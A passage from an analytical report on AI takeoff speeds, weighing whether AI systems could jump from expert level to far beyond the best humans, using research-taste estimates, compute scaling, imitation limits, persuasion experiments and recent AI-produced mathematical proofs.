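Greenblatt estimates that the best few researchers at an AI company are roughly 3 SD above its median employee. The same gap separates a good expert, at 3 SD, from a level of 6 SD, which is 1 SD above the best person in a profession of 2 million. At 1.2 SD per tenfold increase in computing power, a system takes about two years to gain 3 SD. In the rank model, going from 3 to 6 SD takes about four years. At 4 to 6 SD per tenfold increase, it takes five to eight months, which is fast enough to count as a jump.

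The lower rates are consistent with recent AI progress. In programming contests, AI took about three and a half years to go from matching the median contestant to beating the best team. If the best contestants are 4 to 5 SD above the median, that is 1.1 to 1.4 SD a year. On a test of practical virology, GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, outscored 43% of expert virologists, and o3, released in April 2025, outscored 94%. That is a gain of 1.7 SD in 17 months, or 1.2 SD a year.

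An artificial superintelligence at 15 SD would be 10 SD above the best person in a field of 2 million. A system that had just matched that person would need about seven years to reach 15 SD if each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.2 SD, and 17 months even if it added 6 SD.

Greenblatt expects much faster progress, but only because he includes the feedback loop of AI systems doing AI research. His median guess is that effective compute would grow by six orders of magnitude in the first year after AI systems take over that research, which would add 7.2 SD. At the present rate, the same growth takes about five years.

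In Greenblatt's mix, a year of growth raises research taste 1.8-fold, but it also multiplies the number of copies by about 3.6 and the speed of each by 1.3, so the amount of AI labour rises more than fourfold. A company's research output might therefore climb steeply while each system's judgement improved at an unremarkable pace. How much the extra copies help depends on the work. They can test many ideas at once, but a thousand competent physicists working in parallel might still have failed to think of light quanta.

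To gain 3 SD within a year, a system needs either a slope of about 2.6 SD per tenfold increase or about 300-fold growth in effective compute instead of 15-fold. Greenblatt's two estimates from language models and the one implied by the AI Futures Model are all well below that slope. Only the estimates from Go and from human brains reach it, and they least resemble how developers now build general AI systems. Without feedback, the climb is therefore more likely to take two or more years. This is uncertain mainly because nobody has measured the slope above the human range. Greenblatt expects it to move towards the brain's steeper curve once systems are well past the best humans. If that happened earlier, at around expert level, the same growth in effective compute would produce a jump.

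## Ways a system could jump without improving itself

If developers keep adding effective compute to their present methods, AI will probably take two years or more to go from expert level to well beyond every human. Faster progress would require a break from that trend. Writers have suggested four possible causes, none of which requires AI systems to do AI research: a missing ingredient of intelligence, a new learning algorithm, a switch from imitating people to learning from experience, and the ease of copying software and running it fast.

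### A missing ingredient

The main evidence for a missing ingredient comes from chimpanzees. Slate Star Codex puts a chimpanzee's brain at 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, which makes a human brain roughly three times as large. The ratio is also three after adjusting for body size, compared with five between chimpanzees and mice. Humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago, leaving little time for a new brain design to evolve. Yet only humans have farms, laboratories and rockets. If a modest change to an ape's brain could have such effects, a modest change to an AI system might too. Slate Star Codex compares general intelligence to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

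The comparison concerns the step up to human level, which an average person has already taken. It supports a jump beyond the human range only if there is another such ingredient that humans lack, or if AI systems reach expert level without the one humans have. The second is possible, because language models learned much of what they can do from human text. Adding the missing ingredient to a system that already knew what experts know might take it far past them.

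In an influential 2018 reply, *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a chimpanzee's survival depends little on designing technology or passing on knowledge, so evolution was hardly selecting for those abilities. Simple changes that would have greatly improved them could therefore go unused for a long time and then spread quickly once selection shifted. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so Christiano expects them to adopt such changes as they go, making usefulness rise more smoothly.

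His reply assumes that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and that developers won't overlook comparable changes to AI. Richard Ngo, who quotes Christiano at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, gives the first claim a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, though Ngo's numbers are rough guesses.

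Ngo considers why chimpanzees have so little culture. He gives 45% to the explanation most favorable to Christiano, that evolution didn't directly select for it, and 40% to the possibility that culture is of little use to animals whose other mental skills are weak. If each animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill is passed on nine times, on average, before one gets it wrong. At 95%, it is passed on 19 times. A small gain in accuracy could therefore make culture much more valuable, and AI systems might have similar thresholds even if developers aimed for usefulness throughout.

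Researchers also overlook useful ideas. The field of AI dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised simple versions of them in *Perceptrons* (1969). Ngo adds that such an oversight matters more if new ideas make computing power more valuable instead of replacing it. Researchers who find an idea late then have far more computing power to use with it.

Evolution built brains that learn far faster than evolution does, so some writers expect AI training to produce an inner process that likewise learns far faster than the training does. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. One reason is that, before culture, almost everything an animal learned was lost when it died. AI developers have no such bottleneck to remove, since they can already copy what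 one model has learned into the next.

These replies explain why the human leap might have been abrupt even if intelligence usually improves smoothly, but they don't rule out another ingredient that would cause a similar leap. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced a fairly small change that turned a brain suited to apes' problems into one that could do nuclear physics. The chimpanzee comparison is good evidence that such changes can exist, though it only weakly supports the idea that developers have one left to find above expert level.

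### A new learning algorithm on existing hardware

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, gives a more specific version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the human brain has and language models lack. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. Its cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm. People have used the cortex for tasks their ancestors never faced. Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has produced a program that can do what the cortex does.

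He expects a single gaming graphics processor to be enough to train a human-level system once researchers find this algorithm. That is a thousandth of the computing power that went into training language models in 2022. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. A hundred researchers could do 30 person-years of work in about four months. In *AI 2027*, the forecast described in the previous section, the same step takes millions of person-years.

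Byrnes contrasts his view with other fast forecasts using a formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. In forecasts based on self-improvement, recalcitrance rises, but optimisation power rises faster because AI systems supply the effort. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low after the discovery, so an ordinary amount of human effort would sharply increase AI capability. He estimates that going from a seemingly irrelevant method to a superintelligence would take two years or less, and he doesn't rule out that it could happen in a single training run.

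Byrnes expects so little work at the end because he thinks most of it comes earlier. A language model quickly becomes useful by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He thinks anything that could stop such a system from becoming superhuman would also stop it from doing impressive work at all. He challenges critics to name an obstacle that would let a system get most of the way and then hold it back for hundreds of person-years.

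Critics have proposed inefficiency as that obstacle. Early versions of the algorithm might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime. A large data centre could run those versions, and they would be useful long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming processor. Improving the efficiency a thousandfold would take time, and each improvement would make the systems a little better. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick progress either. The core of a language model is simple enough to explain in a short guide, but developers still needed years to bring language models to their present level.

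A further objection is that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably has parts that are useful separately. Developers could find these parts one at a time and gain from each. A defender can answer that people may discover the parts in a different order from evolution. If an engineer copied a modern steam engine piece by piece, it might not run until the last piece was in place.

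Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier. His few examples include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also believes that language models will never become superintelligent, however much developers improve them. Language models have since scored almost perfectly on FrontierMath's research-level problems, which is some evidence against this. But a mathematics test doesn't measure his own example of what they cannot do, which is to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue without human help.

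### Learning from experience instead of people

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games and surpassed the best players. Similar methods have produced superhuman results at other board games and at strategy games, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also lists chip design and the search for better algorithms. Silver and Sutton, two pioneers of this approach, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that general AI systems will also become superhuman by learning mostly from experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes them as saying that in mathematics, coding and science "the knowledge extracted from human data is rapidly approaching a limit".

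The prediction implies a jump only if imitation stalls near human level. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the standard formula for training by imitation, which minimises

−Σ log π(a | s),

where a is what the expert did in situation s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to doing the same. The sum falls as the model gets better at predicting the expert. Nothing in it measures whether the expert's action was a good one, so a model that imitates perfectly repeats the expert's mistakes. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the result a performance "ceiling", and *Echo* (2026) adds that human supervision becomes far more expensive once a system is better than its supervisors.

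A chess experiment showed that this ceiling can be above the level of the best individual teacher. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on written records of games from the website Lichess. The models learned only to continue the text, with no board, no rules and no reward for winning. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. The researchers rated the models by playing them against the chess program Stockfish. The first two models both reached about 1,500, which put the first about 500 points above anybody in its training data. The third didn't exceed the highest rating in its data.

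Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. Suppose 40% of weak players find the right move in some position, and the other 60% divide equally between ten mistakes. A model that chooses each move as often as these teachers did will be right 40% of the time. But each mistake has a probability of only 6%, so a model that always chooses the most likely move will be right every time. The researchers proved that, in their simplified setting, a model cannot beat its best teacher by matching the teachers' frequencies, and must favour the more likely moves. In the experiment, too, the models beat their teachers only when they almost always chose the most likely move.

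A majority vote removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can't correct a mistake that most people share or supply an idea that nobody has had. Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to less varied data. But two models with very different teachers reached the same level, so their small size and lack of a board may also have limited them.

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three ways a model can outdo its teachers. It can remove noise, learn which teacher is reliable on each subject, or combine facts that no single teacher has all of. The researchers tested these with invented facts about imaginary people and places, so that the model couldn't already know the answers. When 100 simulated experts each had only 20% of the facts right but made different mistakes, the model answered more than 80%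 of questions correctly. Learning which expert was reliable on each subject worked when the experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

All three routes need varied teachers and recombine what people already know. Imitation can therefore produce a system that is broader than any human, with an expert's knowledge of both law and cryptography, and somewhat more reliable than each expert. Going far beyond every human in a single field probably requires something besides imitation.

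A system can learn from experience where a program can check the result, as with a proof or a game. In many real settings, the reward is missing or arrives only after a long series of actions, according to *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. A company's strategy may take years to succeed, and even then nobody may know which decision mattered. A jump through experience is therefore still possible in mathematics and programming, but less likely in business or experimental science.

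Developers have also mixed imitation and practice for years, both in the first AlphaGo and in recent language models. If they gradually increase the share of practice, systems will gradually move past what imitation alone can achieve. A jump would require a new way of learning from practice, such as training with a reliable reward for open-ended research.

### Speed, copies and memory

A system could also do far more than any human without being better than an expert at any single task. A second surgeon takes as many years to train as the first, but once developers have trained an AI system, they can run as many copies as they have computers for.

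The computers that trained a system can then run a great many copies of it. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, and generating a token takes about two. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days. The same computers could generate 45 trillion tokens in the next 90 days. If a person thinks the equivalent of ten tokens a second for eight hours a day, that is the work of about 1.7 million people. These figures are illustrative, and real systems generate text less efficiently than the rule suggests. But even with a hundredth as many copies, the company would have more experts than most fields do.

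Byrnes adds that the copies could share what each had learned and exchange information much faster than people can talk. A fast copy might do months' worth of study on a subject in a day.

How much this helps depends on how well research divides between workers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from an economic model in which the pace of research is proportional to L^λ, where L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If a field of 1,000 experts gains 1.7 million more and λ is 0.5, research goes about 41 times as fast. If tripling the workforce only makes research one and a half times as fast, λ is about 0.37, and the same expansion makes research about 16 times as fast. Experiments also limit the speedup. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experimental results that can't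 be sped up, even infinitely fast thinking only halves the project's length.

The increase may not be sudden, though. Developers can also copy systems that are slightly worse than experts and run them faster to compensate, so total output may start to rise well before the systems reach expert level. How suddenly useful output rises depends largely on whether anyone can tell good work from bad. On a task of 1,000 steps, a million copies of a system that gets each step right 99% of the time would produce only about 43 correct results. If a computer can check the results, those 43 are valuable. Otherwise no one can pick them out from nearly a million failures, and copying becomes worthwhile only when the system is more reliable. Success on long tasks rises steeply with reliability per step, so total useful work could leap in fields where results are hard to check, even if the system itself improved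 smoothly.

This route needs the fewest unproven assumptions of the four, since copying software and running it fast are ordinary engineering. But it produces a jump in total output, whereas the argument from Einstein is about a jump in what a single mind can discover.

### How often technologies jump

The history of technology provides a starting estimate of how likely an abrupt advance is. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) examined 37 technological trends. It found ten events that clearly advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and five more that clearly advanced one by between ten and a hundred years. Many of the trends covered centuries, so such events are rare in any given year. The true rate may be even lower, because the researchers were looking for abrupt progress and didn't choose the trends at random.

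Nuclear weapons were among the ten. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3,400 times its own weight. Chemical explosives had improved by only a small factor over centuries. But early nuclear bombs were so expensive that they weren't clearly cheaper than chemical explosives for the same explosive force. AI may likewise jump on one measure while staying near the trend on another.

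A nuclear chain reaction also shows how a smooth change can have an abrupt effect. Suppose that each neutron in a pile of uranium releases 0.99 new ones on average. A single neutron then starts a chain that dies out after about 100 neutrons. If engineers improve the pile by about 2%, so that the average is 1.01, the chain can grow without limit. Researchers built piles that could almost sustain a chain reaction before they built one that could, but the earlier piles gave off little power. So even if every AI system has a slightly worse predecessor, that predecessor may be much less useful.

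The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on these questions in 2008, expects AI to develop gradually, as industry did. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his view, many people invent and improve many technologies, and each technology provides a starting point for others, as gears did for steam engines and steam engines did for railways. On this view, AI's abilities come from many separate improvements, so no single improvement can put a system far ahead of its rivals.

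That conclusion depends on how unequal the improvements are. If their values follow the power law with α of 1.66 used earlier in this report, the largest of 100 improvements typically contributes about 8% of the total, and the chance that one of them contributes at least a quarter is about 1 in 15. This calculation is illustrative, since nobody has measured the value of AI improvements in this way. It suggests that Hanson's argument can hold even if the tail is fairly heavy, but that a single very large contribution would not be very surprising.

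Ngo doubts that other technologies are a good guide, because few of them depend so directly on a resource that is becoming exponentially cheaper. Researchers also understand neural networks less well than engineers understand most machines, which makes a large oversight more likely. However, he notes that people can fill the gaps in an incomplete AI system's abilities, so the system becomes useful before it can do a whole job and its usefulness rises more smoothly.

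### The recent record

AI has progressed very fast since 2023, but no single system has clearly jumped ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests, using a statistical model of the same general kind as Rasch's formula. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives that model 167. The best score therefore rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with about 15 points a year since April 2024 in Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The pace had nearly doubled around April 2024, when developers were beginning to train models to reason at length. That timing gives some support to the idea that learning from experience speeds up progress, but a near-doubling of pace is much less than a jump.

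METR's measure is closer to practical work. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. In March, METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

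A steady doubling of the horizon doesn't require a new mechanism. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, halving that rate doubles its horizon. The increase can still be large. Going from 12 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 11 months if it doubles every 89 days.

METR can no longer tell whether this trend is continuing. When it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR might therefore be unable to measure a jump in the horizon after that point. Epoch's index doesn't have that problem, but it has no reference score for the best human, so it shows how evenly AI has improved but not when AI passed people.

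### How much of the progress is AI's own

AI has contributed to AI research on a small scale for a decade. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* mentions neural networks that found better training methods in 2016 and an AI system that found a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022. The contribution is now much larger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

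Leading a quarter of the work doesn't speed up research by the same proportion. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, each project would take 74% of the original time, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or lower, because experiments take time whoever leads them.

Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR estimated that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the estimate covers well-specified tasks, and any doubling is too recent to count as sustained.

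The steady rise in Epoch's index also doesn't establish that people alone could have kept up the pace. It is consistent with a growing contribution from AI, in which case human researchers by themselves would have been slowing down, perhaps because new improvements were getting harder to find.

Delay also makes the evidence harder to interpret. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* emphasises the generation time, which is how long a feedback loop takes to go round once. An AI system must finish training and start work before it can improve the next system, which then needs its own training. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research in February 2026, so people must have led nearly all the research behind the models the company was using then. Most of the effect of the 26% it led in August will appear only in later models.

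## How much room there is above the best humans

A system can surpass every human at a task and gain almost nothing if the best humans are already close to the limit of what is possible. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a careful child, because the child already plays as well as the game allows. In Go, the best programs are far stronger than the world champion. The value of a jump past the human range depends on how much of science, business and politics is like Go in leaving a lot of room above the best humans.

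### Arguments that people are near the limit

In March 2026 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, argued that intelligence has an upper bound and can't keep growing the way height can. In posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet called intelligence a "conversion ratio", which in his earlier work is roughly how much skill a mind gains from a given amount of experience. He compared raising this ratio to making a ball rounder, since polishing a nearly round ball changes little. He accepts that smart people are still a little below the bound and that machines will have more speed and memory, but he thinks people can get most of those advantages from external tools.

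Intelligence could have an upper limit that is far above any person. Suppose the best possible learner needs 100 examples to master a skill. If a smart person needs 120, there is little room left, but if a smart person needs 10,000, a machine could learn a hundred times as efficiently. The posts that Smith quotes don't measure how far people are from the limit.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that the task itself often limits performance. Chance partly decides many outcomes, which leaves an "irreducible error" that no forecaster can avoid, and they think people are already close to that limit in many areas. They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where human weaknesses left machines a lot of room to do better.

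A common way of grading forecasts illustrates the argument. The penalty for a forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the irreducible error. For an event with a true probability of 70%, it is 0.21. A forecaster who says 60% has an expected penalty of 0.22, so knowing the exact odds would improve her score by less than 5%. But p depends on what a forecaster can find out, so better data can lower the irreducible error in a way that better reasoning cannot. Someone who has seen private polls may know that the chance is 95%, which cuts the error to about 0.05.

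Chaos limits prediction even where nothing is random. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error doubles every two days, measuring ten times as accurately extends a useful forecast by less than seven days, and measuring a thousand times as accurately extends it by about 20. Once existing models describe the physics well, a more intelligent forecaster with the same measurements can't forecast any further ahead.

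Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion also quotes, argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts. But experts can miss conclusions that the known facts support. Einstein, for example, proposed light quanta based on experimental results that other physicists also had.

Others argue that people can in principle understand anything, because they can write down whatever doesn't fit in working memory. On this view, a machine could be faster and more efficient than people, but it could not do things that people never could, the way people do mathematics that chimpanzees never will. This view is hard to reconcile with the differences in intelligence between people. If a mind either has this universal ability or lacks it, the ability should appear at some definite level of intelligence, and it is hard to say whether that level is an IQ of 80, 100 or 130.

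The argument also matters less than it seems to. Given enough time and memory, a computer from 1980 could run any program that a modern one can, but it would take far too long to train a language model. If a machine finished in a week what would take physicists 200 years, the difference would be large even if it were only a difference in speed.

### What fewer errors are worth

The computer scientist Ed Felten published a simple model of these returns on the blog Freedom to Tinker. A right answer is worth R and a wrong one W. People make errors at a constant rate h, while the AI's error rate falls exponentially and reaches h at time t\*. Before t\*, people do the task and AI adds nothing. Afterwards, its advantage over people on each decision is

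(R − W) × h × (1 − exp(−k(t − t\*))),

where k is how fast the error rate falls. The gain is steepest just after t\* and can never exceed (R − W) × h. If the AI's error rate halves every year, half of the possible gain arrives in the first year after it catches up and three-quarters within two. Over several decades, the graph looks like a single step.

How much more a machine can earn than people depends on what errors cost and how many are avoidable. Suppose people are wrong 5% of the time. If a right answer earns £1 and a wrong one earns nothing, a perfect machine earns only 5p more per decision than they do. If each wrong answer costs £100, it earns £5.05 more. If neither people nor machines can get below a 4% error rate, only a fifth of that gain is available.

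Felten warns that the model leaves out some effects, since a better solution to one task may help with others, and people may use a service more once it improves. The model also treats each decision separately, so it doesn't cover long chains of steps in which errors compound. If people get 1% of steps wrong on a 1,000-step task, an AI that matched their error rate would have to halve it four times to succeed more often than not. Most of the gain on such a task would therefore come well after AI had overtaken people on single steps.

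### Reasons to expect ample room

People have played Go for more than two thousand years, and full-time professionals have studied it for centuries, yet a program far surpassed them. Long experience and fierce competition therefore don't guarantee that people are near the limit of a task. Go is a favourable case for machines, though, because its rules are exact and a program can practise entirely on a computer.

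The human brain has limits that machines don't share. It runs on about 20 watts, has to fit through the birth canal and uses neurons that fire at most a few hundred times a second. People also built cities and laboratories soon, in evolutionary terms, after becoming intelligent enough to do so, which suggests that human intelligence is closer to the minimum needed for civilisation than to the maximum possible. These are good reasons to think that far better minds can exist, but weaker reasons to think that such minds would achieve far more at a given task, because some tasks limit how well anyone can do. For example, even the best possible mind can't beat a noughts and crosses player who makes no mistakes.

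In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt suggests estimating the room in each field by comparing people who are good at it, about 2 SD above the median, with the best. If the best achieve much more, the returns to ability probably don't stop right above them. He thinks this is true of AI research. But a system 6 SD above the best human would be further from that person than that person is from the median, and he considers it plausible that returns fall sharply just past the human range. He adds that if one field has little room above the best humans, an AI system might reach the same goal through another.

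Smith proposes in Noahpinion that AI could surpass the best humans in a way that comparisons between people wouldn't reveal, by using "cloud laws", regularities too complex for one person to grasp or explain to another. Researchers spent decades looking for simple laws of conversation with little success, and then language models learned to converse without anyone finding them. If economies or hot plasmas also follow cloud laws, a machine could use patterns that no team of people has been able to use. So far, language is the main example.

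### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor made the testable prediction that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were most confident that AI would not outperform teams of people, especially teams with simple automated tools.

According to reports in September 2026, an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an online forecasting tournament. This is weak evidence against their prediction, because finishing ahead of individual entrants is easier than beating a trained team with tools, and they didn't specify how large a lead would be meaningful.

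Luck also affects tournaments more when irreducible error is high. Suppose two forecasters face 50 independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%. One always says 70% and the other always says 60%. The forecaster who says 60% gets the better total score more than one time in five. A tournament would need over 300 such questions to distinguish them reliably.

A small advantage in accuracy can still be valuable. If a ticket on a betting market costs 60p and has a 70% chance of paying £1, the buyer's expected profit is about 17%. A system slightly more accurate than every human forecaster could make a lot of money this way, at least until prices adjusted, but it still could not tell a government who will win a close election.

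### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including competitive debaters, over almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes.

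| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI at human speed and message length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without those limits | 13.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their results didn't improve significantly. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was above the AI average.

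The AI's advantage came from writing more text, faster. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

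How far the AI exceeded humans depends on the scale. The standard deviation among persuaders of the same kind was only about 0.7 points, so the AI was nearly 6 standard deviations above the coached debaters, but it moved opinions only about 1.4 times as far as they did. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points. If each further tripling added the same amount, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims in one conversation, which few readers would get through.

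The gap was larger for donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' company had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by 21p, while the canvassers increased it by 7p.

There was room above the best human persuaders in text chat, but most of the AI's effect faded. When researchers recontacted people from the attitude experiments, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

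### Open problems in mathematics

An AI that solves an open problem has done something no person has yet done, though people might be capable of it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

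Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five, after more than $220,000 of computing. These scores may understate its mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can be a huge task in itself. An 18-page proof for an earlier Erdős problem became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

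On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 Erdős problems had been solved, many of them in that release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

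*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the release four days after it appeared. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. The most striking result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers occur. Mathematicians had long known that the nontrivial zeros lie in a certain strip, but could exclude them only from a sliver at its edges. The new proof excludes them from a quarter of the strip.

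About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs. Lean doesn't make the mistakes a tired referee makes, but somebody still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had done so for the release as a whole. OpenAI had already repaired 14 manuscripts and withdrawn three. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error caused all three withdrawals because two of the papers relied on a construction in the third. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its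 model failed to solve.

On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is the first half of a problem with a million-dollar prize. Two weeks later, a committee of five physicists that OpenAI had convened accepted the proof after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. Its members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

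Written proofs and Lean code can also differ. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how a team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another prize problem, didn't match the accompanying paper. The team's leader still thinks the code contains a valid solution.

These results are strong evidence that people were not near the limit in mathematics, even if a sizeable minority of the unchecked proofs fail. They are weaker evidence of how far above people the model is, because a system only modestly better than people could solve much of a backlog of open problems at once. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang-Mills problem, told Mint that the proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s. He believes ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by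 the 1990s. If he is right, having too few such mathematicians held people back more than a lack of ability did. He guesses that the second half of the problem, which has no comparable groundwork, is still far from solved.

Mathematics can also establish exactly where a limit is. Multiplying large matrices takes up much of the computing in AI, and the number of steps for two n × n matrices grows roughly as n raised to some exponent. The best earlier methods had reached an exponent of about 2.37. In late November OpenAI claimed in a paper to have found a method with an exponent of 2.25 and a proof that no method can do better. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the lower exponent alone would cut the steps about threefold, although methods of this type have often been too cumbersome to use. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports the claim,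 which independent experts had yet to confirm. If it is correct, human methods had room for improvement, but even a far more intelligent system could not lower the exponent again.

### Which tasks have room

| Task | What limits performance | Room above the best humans |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Perfect play only draws | None |
| Labelling ordinary photographs | A practised person is already right about 95% of the time | Small, unless errors are costly |
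| Forecasting political events | Chance and missing information | Probably small in accuracy, and untested against trained teams |
| Changing opinions by text | How much people will read, and how soon they forget | Moderate at first, and small after ten months |
| Raising small donations by text | How much people are willing to give | About three times the canvassers' effect, in one experiment |
| Solving open mathematical problems | Unknown for most problems | Large |
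| Go | Perfect play, which nobody has found | Very large |

The tasks with the most room above the best humans are ones where a computer can check the result and a system can practise easily. That may be partly because those are the tasks where researchers can measure a lead. Nobody has run a comparable test of choosing experiments, founding companies or proposing physical theories, the tasks that matter most for the argument from Einstein. Theoretical physics probably falls between mathematics and forecasting in how much room it has. A physicist can derive much from existing data, but only an experiment can decide between two theories that fit the data equally well.

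Smith suspects that everyday judgement has little room for improvement. If he asked the mathematician Terence Tao where to have lunch, he would expect an answer about as good as a fairly smart ordinary person's. If a machine could do no better, that would not be evidence of a general limit on intelligence, because choosing a restaurant depends mostly on taste and what is nearby.

### Why the economy has changed so little

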